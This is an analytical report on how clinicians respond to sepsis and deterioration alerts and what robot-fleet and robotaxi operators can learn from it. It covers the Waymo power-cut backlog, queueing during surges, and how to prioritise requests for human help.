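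Timing can also lead staff to dismiss an alert. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described quickly closing alerts that appeared as they opened a chart, because they had opened it to do something else. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies that looked at alerts from monitors that patients wear. Thirty found mainly negative effects, and in some of them staff deliberately switched alarms off.

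### Ignoring an alert and judging it false

A high override rate doesn't prove that staff are doing anything wrong. If 90% of alerts are false, a perfect clinician would override 90% of them. Ancker and colleagues could not check which overrides were justified, because nobody had reviewed the alerts by hand. They found that clinicians who had overridden a reminder once overrode 88% of its repeats for the same patient, compared with 52% if they had accepted the first one. A clinician who overrides every repeat may have stopped reading them, or may have had a good reason the first time that still applies.

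TREWS provides better evidence because clinicians record what they think. Over two years it flagged 31,591 hospital encounters, and clinicians entered a judgement for 28,243 of them (89%). In earlier studies of similar tools, Henry and colleagues report, clinicians typically responded to between 6% and 45% of alerts. The researchers identified sepsis cases afterwards from the records, and the published counts imply roughly this table for the alerts that clinicians judged:

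| | Confirmed as sepsis | Dismissed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 5,388 | 2,233 | 7,621 |
| No sepsis | 5,256 | 15,366 | 20,622 |
| Total | 10,644 | 17,599 | 28,243 |

Acting as a second test after the model, the clinicians recognised 71% of the real cases among these alerts and correctly dismissed 75% of the false ones. Overall, 27% of the alerts were real cases. The share was 51% among alerts that clinicians confirmed and 13% among those they dismissed. Most dismissals were therefore right, but a dismissed patient was still about six times as likely to have sepsis as the average patient in these hospitals, whose chance was 2.1%.

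The model flagged 82% of all sepsis cases, but clinicians confirmed 55% of all cases. In most of the flagged cases that went unconfirmed, a clinician had looked at the alert and disagreed with it. In relatively few, no clinician answered. Training staff to open more alerts would therefore recover fewer cases than helping them judge the alerts they already open.

The table probably makes clinicians look somewhat worse than they were. Clinicians recorded whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, while the later definition allowed up to 48 hours between signs of infection and organ damage, so some dismissals may have been right when they were made. Some of the 5,256 "wrong" confirmations may also have been for patients whose early treatment prevented organ damage, though other patients probably received antibiotics they didn't need. Critical Care Reviews lists potential harms of sepsis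 alerts, including overdiagnosis and more use of antibiotics that act against many kinds of bacteria.

Henry and colleagues also used a stricter test, limited to sepsis patients who had no antibiotic order before the alert, whose alert a clinician answered within three hours, and who later needed at least four days of antibiotics (or received them until they died or left for hospice or another hospital). Doctors clearly came to believe these patients had an infection, but clinicians had still dismissed 712 of the 2,463 alerts, or 29%.

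Clinicians were more likely to dismiss these patients' alerts if the patient was younger, lacked key symptoms of sepsis or was very ill in ways that could have another explanation. This is understandable, but it means they tended to reject alerts when they didn't already suspect sepsis, which limits what the alerts can add to staff's own observations.

Dismissals were also more common between 3 p.m. and 7 a.m. Henry and colleagues suggest that busy staff may have found it quicker to dismiss an alert than to confirm it and complete the paperwork that followed. If so, some dismissals recorded as judgements were just a quick way to clear the alert. A hospital can't tell from a dismissal alone whether anyone examined the patient.

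### Alerts sent straight to the treating clinician

The simplest system alerts the clinicians treating the patient and lets them decide how to respond. *An electronic health record based severe sepsis alert* describes a trial that randomly assigned patients with signs of severe sepsis to usual care with or without an alert to their clinicians. It included 1,123 adults on the wards of a teaching hospital between November 2014 and March 2015.

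The alert made no measurable difference. Three hours after the patients met the alert criteria, 35% of one group and 37% of the other had new antibiotic orders. The groups also did not differ significantly in deaths, long stays, transfers to intensive care or the share given a large volume of fluids. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in antibiotic orders extends nearly 6 percentage points on either side of the estimate, so the trial could have missed a small benefit but probably not a large one.

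When a trial randomises individual patients, the same doctors may treat patients in both groups. A doctor who has just had three sepsis alerts may look harder for sepsis in the next patient, even one in the group without alerts, which would reduce the difference between the groups. A trial can avoid this by switching the alert on for a whole ward or hospital at once.

*Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* summarises a trial in which Scott and colleagues tested two machine-learning models for septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis. Sites switched on a visible alert in random order. The main measure of early sepsis treatment was 39.0% in one condition and 38.9% in the other, and the alert had no material effect on the time to antibiotics or the number of patients who went into shock.

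Studies of alerts for general deterioration had similar results. Escobar and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues, in which alerts shortened hospital stays but didn't reduce deaths or transfers to intensive care. They also cite a hospital system that automated NEWS and saw no change in either. Staff there complained about the number of alerts, and the nurses largely ignored the score.

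A trial in one emergency department had more hopeful results. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, randomised 598 patients to two groups. For one group, Epic's original sepsis model alerted both the emergency clinicians and a pharmacist. These patients received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. They also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (a median of 24.1 days against 22.5).

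The trial used the same model that did poorly in the outside tests described earlier, so even an inaccurate alert can speed up care. One plausible reason is that the pharmacist could help with the step that was late, getting the antibiotic to the patient. But the researchers switched on both alerts together, so we can't tell how much the pharmacist contributed. The trial was also small and took place in one department. Randomised evidence is rare. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 review, included 22 studies of emergency department alerts, and only one was a randomised trial.

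### Kaiser's remote nurses and hospital deaths

Kaiser Permanente introduced the Advance Alert Monitor at 19 hospitals, one or a few at a time, between August 2016 and January 2019. Escobar and colleagues compared patients who reached the alert threshold at hospitals using the system with patients who would have triggered an alert at hospitals not yet using it. The comparison group also included patients from the year before the first hospital started using it.

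| | System on | System off |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays that reached the threshold | 15,487 | 28,462 |
| Admitted to intensive care | 17.7% | 20.9% |
| Average stay among survivors | 6.5 days | 7.2 days |
| Died within 30 days of the alert | 15.8% | 20.4% |

After adjustment for age, severity of illness, existing diseases and trends over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the system on (95% interval 10% to 22%). Escobar and colleagues put the absolute difference at 3.8 percentage points. If the program caused the whole difference, it prevented one death for about every 26 patients who reached the threshold. That would be a very large benefit for 26 chart reviews and a smaller number of bedside visits.

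The program may not have caused this result. Only the three sites expected to have the most deaths and similar events started in random order. The other 16 started when it suited the implementation teams, and most patients treated with the system on came later than those treated with it off. The researchers adjusted for gradual change over time, but this can't fully remove the effect of another improvement made at each hospital around the time the program started.

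They looked for such effects among the 504,889 stays in which the patient never reached the threshold. Deaths among these patients hardly changed (adjusted relative risk 0.97, interval 0.93 to 1.02). This suggests that care hadn't simply improved for everyone, and that the extra attention to alerted patients hadn't harmed the rest. But admissions to intensive care fell by about 6% in this group, so something besides the alerts may have been changing.

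Escobar and colleagues found that fewer patients died, but they couldn't find what staff did differently. They saw no clinically important differences in treatments, in how often staff took vital signs or in decisions about resuscitation. Patients were less likely to die without first being referred to palliative care, but that doesn't explain why fewer died. The benefit may have come from things the records don't capture, such as an experienced nurse arriving sooner. The researchers say they can't rule out a broad change in hospital culture instead.

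Remote screening was one part of a package that also included dedicated nurses, set procedures, staff training and follow-up. The study compared the whole package with nothing, so it doesn't show whether screening the alerts itself helped. Kaiser could also spread the cost over 21 hospitals (the 19 plus two pilot sites), and Escobar and colleagues doubt that many other hospitals could afford the same program.

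### Prompt and late responders in TREWS

Among sepsis patients at the Johns Hopkins hospitals, the typical time from a TREWS alert to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. In a companion paper, Adams and colleagues (2022) also found fewer deaths among patients whose alerts were confirmed in that time. These differences may not be the effect of using TREWS properly.

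But a useless alert could produce the same pattern. Suppose a hospital has 100 sepsis patients, and the alert has no effect on when doctors treat them. Sixty have obvious signs, so their doctors order antibiotics within an hour and confirm the alert when they notice the icon. The other 40 are hard to diagnose, so their doctors dismiss the alert or don't respond to it, and order antibiotics after three hours. Patients whose alerts were confirmed would still get antibiotics two hours sooner than the rest.

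Henry and colleagues adjusted for symptoms, severity, age, time of day and the clinician's past use of the tool, which should remove some of this bias. They couldn't adjust for how strongly the doctor already suspected sepsis, because the record doesn't show this. The best available measure of suspicion is the confirmation, and a doctor who records that a patient has sepsis is more likely to order antibiotics soon.

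They also compared patients whose alert got any answer within three hours with those whose alert didn't, and found a smaller difference of 1.12 hours. This comparison is less circular because a dismissal counts as an answer. But clinicians who answer alerts quickly may be the ones who are at the computer, less busy or generally quicker to act, and such clinicians would probably treat patients sooner even without the alert.

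TREWS may still work, but to find out, a hospital would need to compare patients for whom the system was on with similar patients for whom it was off, regardless of how their doctors responded to the alert. The Johns Hopkins hospitals started using TREWS on different dates, so they could have randomized the order and made this comparison at little extra cost. An independent test would also be useful because Henry and Suchi Saria, a senior author, are entitled to revenue from Bayesian Health, the company that Saria founded and that licenses the technology.

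### Patients just above and just below the threshold

A hospital that can't run a randomised trial can still estimate an alert's effect by comparing patients just below and just above the alert threshold, a method called regression discontinuity. If the threshold is 65, a patient whose score peaks at 64.9 is nearly identical to one whose score reaches 65.0, but only the second triggers an alert. If outcomes jump at 65, the alert is the likely cause, as long as nobody can move scores across the threshold and nothing else changes there.

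Gallo and colleagues studied a deterioration alert at Stanford Hospital in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*. When a patient's score on the Epic Deterioration Index reached 65, the patient's nurse and doctor got an alert with instructions to meet for a short, structured discussion and work through a checklist. Among patients with scores near 65, those who triggered the alert were 10.4 percentage points less likely to need an escalation of care.

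This is a large effect for a score that ranked below both versions of NEWS in Edelson and colleagues' comparison. Stanford's own validation had put both sensitivity and PPV at only about 20% at the hospital's threshold. The result fits the idea that a clear next step can make up for a mediocre score. The same may have happened with the children's sepsis alert described earlier, which prompted a similar meeting.

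This result calls for caution because the method measures the effect only for patients with scores close to 65, and the sickest patients may benefit more or less. Also, the events that the index predicts include calls to the rapid response team. If the study's "escalations" include these calls too, some of the reduction may have occurred because the nurse and doctor dealt with problems they would otherwise have passed to that team. This would save the team's time without necessarily preventing patients from getting worse.

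### A simple alert on 45 wards

*Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) describes the protocol for SCREEN, a stepped-wedge trial in Saudi Arabia. Every ward starts without the alert, and at fixed intervals another randomly chosen group of wards turns it on, until all have it. Because the order is random, researchers can compare wards with and without the alert in the same month. They still have to adjust for changes over time, since more wards have the alert in later months. Kaiser's rollout was also staggered, but the order was not random for most of its hospitals.

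SCREEN's alert went off when a patient had at least two of three signs: a breathing rate of at least 22 a minute, a systolic blood pressure of 100 or lower, and an altered mental state. It needed no machine learning. Until a ward's turn came, the system calculated the alerts but hid them from staff, which gave the researchers a fair comparison group.

The results appeared in *JAMA* in 2024 and covered about 60,000 patients on 45 wards in five hospitals. The risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower while the alert was on, with a 95% interval from 7% to 23%. When the alert was shown rather than hidden, staff were more likely to order a lactate test and about twice as likely to order intravenous fluids. This change in treatment makes the lower death rate more believable than Kaiser's, where nobody could find such a change.

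SCREEN is the strongest evidence that a sepsis alert can save lives, because it combined random order with a very large number of patients. But a visible alert had no measurable effect in the trial of 1,123 ward patients or in Scott and colleagues' trial, and neither a better model nor a more elaborate response explains why SCREEN did so much better. The smaller of those trials couldn't have detected a 15% fall in deaths, which may explain part of the difference. The Saudi wards in SCREEN may also have had more room to improve, since an alert can speed up treatment only where treatment is often late.

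None of these trials kept the model the same and varied only the response, so they can't show which response is best. At most, they suggest that the same kind of alert can help in one hospital and do nothing in another, and that accuracy alone doesn't predict where it will help. A hospital with a new alert therefore has good reason to switch it on ward by ward in random order and track deaths and treatment times, even if the model did well elsewhere.

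### A first-line screener for robot alerts

A robot fleet could copy Kaiser by having one person check each alert before it interrupts the skilled operator. In the hypothetical 40-robot fleet from the section on thresholds, handling alerts at two minutes each overloaded the operator when the failure rate was 2%. A screener could spend 30 seconds on a video clip for each alert and pass on only the ones that look real.

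| Per hour | No screener | Screener as accurate as TREWS clinicians | More accurate screener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real alerts passed on | 8.6 | 6.1 | 8.2 |
| False alerts passed on | 23.5 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| PPV for the operator | 27% | 50% | 78% |
| Operator's time | 64 minutes | 24 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Screener's time | none | 16 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Real alerts lost | none | 2.5 | 0.4 |

The middle column uses the 71% and 75% from the TREWS table, and the last column assumes the screener recognises 95% of real failures and 90% of false alarms. Both screeners save the operator about 40 minutes an hour, but the less accurate one discards more than a quarter of the failures the detector caught. A team should measure the screener's accuracy as carefully as the detector's. Judging a video of a robot is probably easier than diagnosing sepsis because a dropped beaker is easy to see, though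 a robot that is about to drop one may look normal.

Time is the bigger obstacle. Kaiser's alerts predict 12 hours ahead, so a few minutes of chart review use up very little of the warning. HELP's tasks are over within minutes, and 30 seconds of screening could use up all of it. The robot could stop while the screener looks, as HELP's robots already do when a takeover signal arrives. A false alert would then briefly delay one robot rather than interrupt the operator. Stopping doesn't help if the beaker is already slipping, so alerts for failures this fast should probably go straight to whoever can take control.

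HELP's Floor Operator would be a natural screener but also resets workspaces. Kaiser's rapid response nurses had no patients of their own, so we should not expect similar results from someone who screens between other jobs.

### Recording why an operator dismissed an alert

A robot team that logs only alerts and takeovers has the same problem as Ancker and colleagues. When no takeover follows an alert, the team can't tell whether the operator checked the robot and found nothing wrong, or nobody looked. The team could separate these cases by having the operator choose a reason from a short list: "robot is fine", "in trouble but likely to recover", "someone is already helping" or "can't tell". An alert that expires without an answer should count as ignored.

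The team could then check the answers against what happened. This is much easier than in a hospital, where researchers still argue afterwards about which patients had sepsis. Most robot tasks succeed or fail within minutes, and there is usually a video. If robots that operators marked as fine later fail in 10% of attempts, compared with 2% for the fleet, operators are dismissing real warnings. The team can then look at which kinds of warning they dismiss.

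At five seconds per answer, 24 false alerts an hour would take two minutes, which seems acceptable. People may pick the top item on the list just to make the alert go away. Given the evening dismissals at Johns Hopkins, confirming an alert should probably be as quick as dismissing one, so that tired operators don't choose either because it is quicker. The team could also have a second person review a random sample of dismissals. All of this is an inference from hospital software, since none of the robot studies described so far recorded reasons for dismissal.

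A dismissal shouldn't make the next alert from the same robot easier to ignore. The clinicians who overrode a reminder once and then 88% of its repeats may have been right, because a patient's need for a vaccine changes slowly, but a robot's situation can change completely in ten seconds. A second alert after a dismissal could show what has changed since the operator last looked. If nothing has changed, the software probably shouldn't send one.

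### Naming the suspected fault

An operator who gets the message "robot 17: high risk" has to work out what is wrong before acting, whereas "robot 17: gripper closed, no object detected" shows the operator where to look. TREWS similarly lists the factors behind each alert. Henry and colleagues think this may have contributed to the high response rate, but they didn't test it against a version that showed only the score.

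Some robot detectors could already give a rough reason for an alert. FIPER scores unfamiliar images and uncertain movements separately, so an operator might check for a strange object or a blocked camera when the images are unfamiliar, and show the robot which way to go when its movements are uncertain. But these labels only describe what the detector measured, and a robot can be uncertain for many reasons.

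Giving the operator a wrong reason for an alert could be worse than giving none. If the alert lists a missed grasp as its reason and the operator sees the object firmly in the gripper, the operator may dismiss the alert without noticing that the robot is about to hit a shelf. This is a realistic worry because, in the TREWS results, clinicians more often dismissed true alerts when the patient lacked the symptoms they expected. A team could test for this by hiding the reason on a random half of alerts for a few weeks, then comparing how quickly operators respond and how many real failures they dismiss with and without it.

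There is less evidence on how robot operators respond to better and worse alerts. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the learned method sent fewer alerts than the fixed rule, and a larger share of them led to help and progress. That fits Ancker and colleagues' finding that people are more likely to accept alerts when they get fewer, more useful ones. But the learned method also chose moments when help was more likely to work, so the difference doesn't show that operators trusted its alerts more.

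The participants were also watching only one robot, so they could notice trouble without an alert. Ancker and colleagues cite research from other fields in which frequent false alarms made people less responsive to alarms and sometimes worse at the task the alarms interrupted. Someone watching twenty robots would be more exposed to both effects. They would also rely more on the detector to catch failures, because a robot that fails without an alert may go unnoticed until its task runs out of time. An experiment for such fleets should therefore vary false alarms and missed failures separately, and record how often operators check robots that have sent no alert.

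## When many patients or robots need help at once

The workload figures for the hypothetical 40-robot fleet are based on the assumption that alerts arrive fairly evenly through the hour, which is reasonable when robots get into trouble for unrelated reasons. But a power cut, a bad software update or a delivery of unfamiliar objects can stop many robots within the same minute, and then the hourly average doesn't predict well how long each robot waits.

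### Twenty requests in one minute

Suppose a fleet sends 20 help requests an hour to two operators, and each request takes one operator two minutes. That is 40 minutes of work for two people who have 120 minutes between them. If requests arrive at random times and handling times vary randomly around two minutes, the standard formula for a two-server queue gives an average wait of about 15 seconds.

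If all 20 arrive together, the operators take them two at a time. The first pair gets help immediately, the second pair after two minutes, and the last pair waits 18 minutes before anyone starts on it. The average wait is nine minutes, although the hourly workload hasn't changed. With $N$ simultaneous requests, $c$ operators and $s$ minutes per request, the last robot waits

$$\left(\left\lceil \frac{N}{c} \right\rceil - 1\right) \times s.$$

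Doubling the staff to four operators would cut the longest wait to eight minutes. Starting on every robot within two minutes would take ten operators, and each would have only about four minutes of work an hour.

Operators could try to help several robots at once. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) asked 23 people to guide between one and four simulated vehicles through road works. All the requests arrived together, and participants had 120 seconds to resolve them. People could handle several requests, but their performance got worse, and four had already proved highly demanding in pilot tests. Helping several robots at once is therefore unlikely to clear a queue of 20.

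### Sepsis alerts in the first weeks of COVID-19

Hospitals had a slower surge in the spring of 2020. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from Epic's original sepsis model in four health systems before and after their first COVID-19 cases. They used a threshold of 6 at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

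| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first row and the fourth, the number of patients fell by 35% while the number of alerts rose by 43%. A hospital that planned its sepsis response around occupied beds would have expected alerts to fall by about a third.

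Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so they had fewer of the healthier patients. This explains some of the rise in the percentage column but none of the rise in total alerts. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would be 14%, not 21%. The additional 410 alerts a day must have come from a change in who was in hospital or in how the model scored patients.

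Singh, who also worked on this study, gives both explanations in Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Patients in the first wave were sicker than surgical patients, and the model may also have become less accurate because the mix of patients changed so suddenly. Wong and colleagues didn't measure the model's accuracy, so their study can't separate the two explanations.

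Correct alerts also take up staff time. The response they triggered may not have suited COVID-19 patients, since many hospitals had built their sepsis procedures around bacterial infections. At the University of Michigan, nurses said they were getting too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. This ended the interruptions, along with any useful warnings about patients with ordinary sepsis.

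### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the answer. The agent advises the car but doesn't drive it.

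According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but sent a spike of confirmation requests. The backlog delayed the answers, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. The timeline below combines the company's January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026) with the mayor's text messages and other reporting in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

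| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic signals go dark. Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them for several hours. |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because some of its own facilities have lost power. |
| 16:00 | Waymo tells a newspaper that it is still serving the city. |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual level, and answers slow down. |
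| 17:46 | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up efforts to park the cars or bring them back. |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo points out that the total includes stops for ordinary traffic and other drivers' behaviour, so it overstates the trouble at dark signals. But the company doesn't give the number of confirmation requests or how long they went unanswered, which would be the best measures of the backlog. It also doesn't explain why the surge came five hours after the first signals failed.

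Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative conceded a "small number of instances" in which the company's cars obstructed first responders. The magazine Fast Company reviewed city records and found that one car had held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, according to GSMinfo's summary in *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*.

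Lost mobile coverage may have contributed. Experts in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* suspected that the cars couldn't reach the remote agents, and CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the cars lost contact when the 5G network failed. Waymo's accounts mention only the backlog. It would be useful to know how much each problem contributed, because extra agents can't help a car that has no connection.

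### How 70 agents can fall behind

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. About half of the agents work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The agents answer requests and don't watch the cars continuously, so one person can serve many cars on an ordinary day.

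A hypothetical calculation shows how quickly this could change. Suppose all 829 cars were on the road together, each reached a dark signal every two minutes, and each request took an agent 30 seconds to answer. The 70 agents could answer 140 requests a minute, while the cars would reach about 415 signals a minute. The agents could keep up if cars requested help at a quarter of the signals. If cars requested help at half of them, the number of waiting cars would keep growing, even with all 70 agents worldwide working on San Francisco.

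Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo couldn't deal with so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as they started having trouble, which by Waymo's timeline was almost an hour before it did. An earlier suspension would probably have reduced the congestion, but it couldn't have cleared the streets immediately, because cars already in traffic still had to find somewhere to park or cross more dark signals.

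Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, says in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that the government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. This would help with a backlog but would be expensive if the extra agents did nothing else, as with the ten operators in the earlier example. Training other employees to step in during a surge would cost less, but they would need to be able to start within minutes.

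### Asking less often

Waymo made two changes to address the surge. An internal alarm now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so staff can respond sooner. Staff can also mark a region as having a blackout, and cars there receive this information so that they send fewer requests.

The second change probably works because a single dark signal is ambiguous. The signal may have lost power, or the car's cameras may be missing a light that is on. Once a person marks the whole district as having no power, the first explanation becomes much more likely, and hundreds of cars have less reason to send separate queries about the signals there.

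Reducing requests can shorten waits more than adding staff. In the example with 20 requests and two operators, if 15 of the robots no longer needed to send a request, the longest wait would fall from 18 minutes to four. Getting the same result with all 20 requests would take seven operators. But a mistake in the shared information would affect every car at once. If the power came back at some junctions while the region was still marked, cars might too readily treat a signal as dead, so the marking needs frequent updates.

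Both remedies rely on knowing the cause, and the next surge may have a different one. Information about power cuts would not have helped on 4 July 2026, when robotaxis stalled among more than 100,000 people who had come to watch San Francisco's fireworks. The city had prepared for the event with a geofence, a virtual boundary that limits where the cars may drive. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that tow trucks couldn't get through the traffic and that some removals took three to four hours.

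Waymo acted sooner when a storm hit on 18 November 2026. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* reports that the company said it had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet before pausing service at about 11 a.m. Flooding still stranded two cars, but a smaller fleet can send fewer requests for help and block fewer streets, whatever the cause.

After the power cut, California's two robotaxi regulators said they were looking into it, and the Department of Motor Vehicles said it was drafting rules for remote drivers. In July 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reported on proposed federal standards meant to stop robotaxis from blocking first responders. A month later, the Public Utilities Commission let Waymo expand across 18 counties (*Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions*, Los Angeles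 Times, 2026). But in November, the Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's cars from state freeways after more recent incidents (*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, Kelety, 2026).

### Staffing for batches

A large fleet normally needs fewer operators per robot than a small one, because random ups and downs in demand partly cancel out. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2020) studies what happens when requests to a remote support centre arrive in large batches rather than one at a time. In the design it considers, when a car detects an uncertain situation ahead, software simulates many ways the situation could develop and sends each one to a different person, so a single car creates a batch of tasks.

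In the limit where the model's batch size and number of operators grow large together, the number of unfinished tasks jumps when a batch arrives and falls gradually as people work. The jumps don't average out, even in a large system. The centre's managers choose enough operators to keep the chance of exceeding capacity acceptably small.

A simpler calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose there are always enough operators, batches of $n$ requests arrive at random times, and handling times are exponentially distributed. If $L$ operators are busy on average, the variance of the number busy is

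$$L \times \frac{n+1}{2}.$$

For single requests ($n = 1$), the variance is $L$. The table shows the average plus two standard deviations, a rough guide to the staff needed, for a fleet and for another four times its size. The larger fleet's batches are also four times as large, as they would be if a power cut stopped the same share of each fleet.

| | Smaller fleet | Larger fleet |
|---|---|---|
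| Operators busy on average | 10 | 40 |
| Staff needed if requests arrive singly | 16 | 53 |
| Staff needed if requests arrive in batches | 30 (batches of 20) | 120 (batches of 80) |

A fleet four times as large needs only about 3.2 times the staff when requests arrive one at a time, but four times the staff when they arrive in batches. These figures are illustrative, and Daw and colleagues warn that estimates based on a normal distribution can be unreliable when batches are infrequent.

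The paper also concludes that a remote centre is substantially more efficient than a safety driver in every car, but this doesn't mean such a centre could have coped with the power cut. Each batch in its analysis comes from one car's request. The paper mentions disasters as another source of large batches, but applying its analysis to hundreds of cars that stop together is an inference.

### Urgency and the benefit of help

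Helping the patient or robot with the highest risk score first may not do the most good, because risk and the benefit of help can be very different. A robot whose beaker has already slipped may have a failure score near 100%, but an operator can do nothing about it. Similarly, some hospital patients have high scores but can't be helped by intensive care.

Conversely, a robot with a modest score may be holding up several others. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stopped robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. He points out that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the software treats each car separately. He also speculates that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests can make delays grow well beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause.

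Smith's rule, a 1956 result from scheduling theory (by a different Smith), gives a way to set the order. Let $w$ be the harm done by each minute that a job stays unfinished and $s$ the number of minutes the job takes. The operator should do the jobs in descending order of $w/s$.

To see why, take two neighbouring jobs in the queue, A and B. Doing A first makes B wait an extra $s_A$ minutes, which adds $w_B s_A$ to the total weighted wait. Doing B first adds $w_A s_B$ instead. A should therefore go first if $w_B s_A < w_A s_B$, which is the same as $w_A/s_A > w_B/s_B$. Swapping any neighbouring pair that is in the wrong order lowers the total, so the best order has no such pairs.

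In this invented example, one operator has four robots waiting, and the cost of delay is the number of robots standing idle:

| Robot | Risk score | Robots idle until it gets help ($w$) | Minutes of help ($s$) | $w/s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: beaker already broken, a cleaner is on the way | 95% | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| B: arm jammed, one other robot waiting for its output | 80% | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| C: unsure about an object | 60% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
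| D: stopped in an aisle with five robots behind it | 40% | 6 | 2 | 3 |

If the operator helps the robots in order of risk, they finish A after 3 minutes, B after 7, C after 8 and D after 10. The robots lose 2 × 7 + 1 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 82 minutes. Smith's rule gives the opposite order, D, C, B, A, which reduces the loss to 29 minutes.

If another robot, E, had to move before the operator could free D, the two could count as one job. If E accounted for one idle robot and needed one minute of help, the pair's ratio would be (1 + 6)/(1 + 2), or about 2.3, and the pair would still go first. The operator would start with E, even though E's own ratio is only 1.

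Smith's rule assumes that each minute of delay does the same harm. This is fairly realistic for idle robots but wrong for a beaker that will fall in 20 seconds, because help is worthless after the fall. When a fire engine is stuck behind a car, $w$ also needs to be much larger than a count of idle cars would make it. Someone also has to estimate how long help will take and whether it will work. Jiang and colleagues' software suggests that a robot can learn to make the second estimate.

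### Rationing answers among AI agents

Even with good estimates, scoring each robot separately can put them in the wrong order. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) studies software agents that share one person who can answer their questions. Each agent lacks a piece of information, such as the longest delivery time that a purchasing manager will accept. In each period, it can search old records for the answer or do other parts of its task, and it can also send the person a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. An agent can keep searching while it waits and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

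Searching becomes less promising after each failure. If the records contain the answer with probability $p$, and one search finds an answer that is there with probability $\alpha$, then after $k$ failures the next search succeeds with probability

$$\frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1 - p + p\,(1-\alpha)^k}.$$

With $p$ = 0.6 and $\alpha$ = 0.5, this is 30% for the first search, 21% for the second and 14% for the third. But if an agent has other work to do, asking before its searches fail can be better, because the person may answer while it works.

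The other work can also make separate scores fail. Suppose an operator answers one question a minute. A busy robot has two minutes of other work left, and each minute until it finishes its task adds 5 to the total penalty. An idle robot can't do anything without an answer and finishes as soon as it gets one. Each minute until then adds 2.

- **One busy robot and one idle robot:** the operator should answer the idle robot first, for a total cost of 12 instead of 14. The busy robot loses nothing by getting its answer in the second minute.
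- **Two busy robots and one idle robot:** the operator should answer both busy robots first. This costs 26, while starting with the idle robot costs at least 27, because one busy robot would then get its answer too late.

Each robot is in the same state in both cases, but the right robot to help first changes, so no score based on one robot at a time can give both answers. Wang and colleagues prove the general result for their model. Smith's rule still holds in the special case where only the person can supply the missing information and the agents have no other work.

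Finding the exact best plan becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows, so they propose a method based on pairs. For every two tasks, it calculates the lowest cost when they share the person, then subtracts the cost of each task when it has the person to itself. The difference measures how much the two tasks delay each other. In 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, plans based on these differences cost on average 0.07% more than the best possible plan, and 18% to 31% less than three common rules for deciding when to ask.

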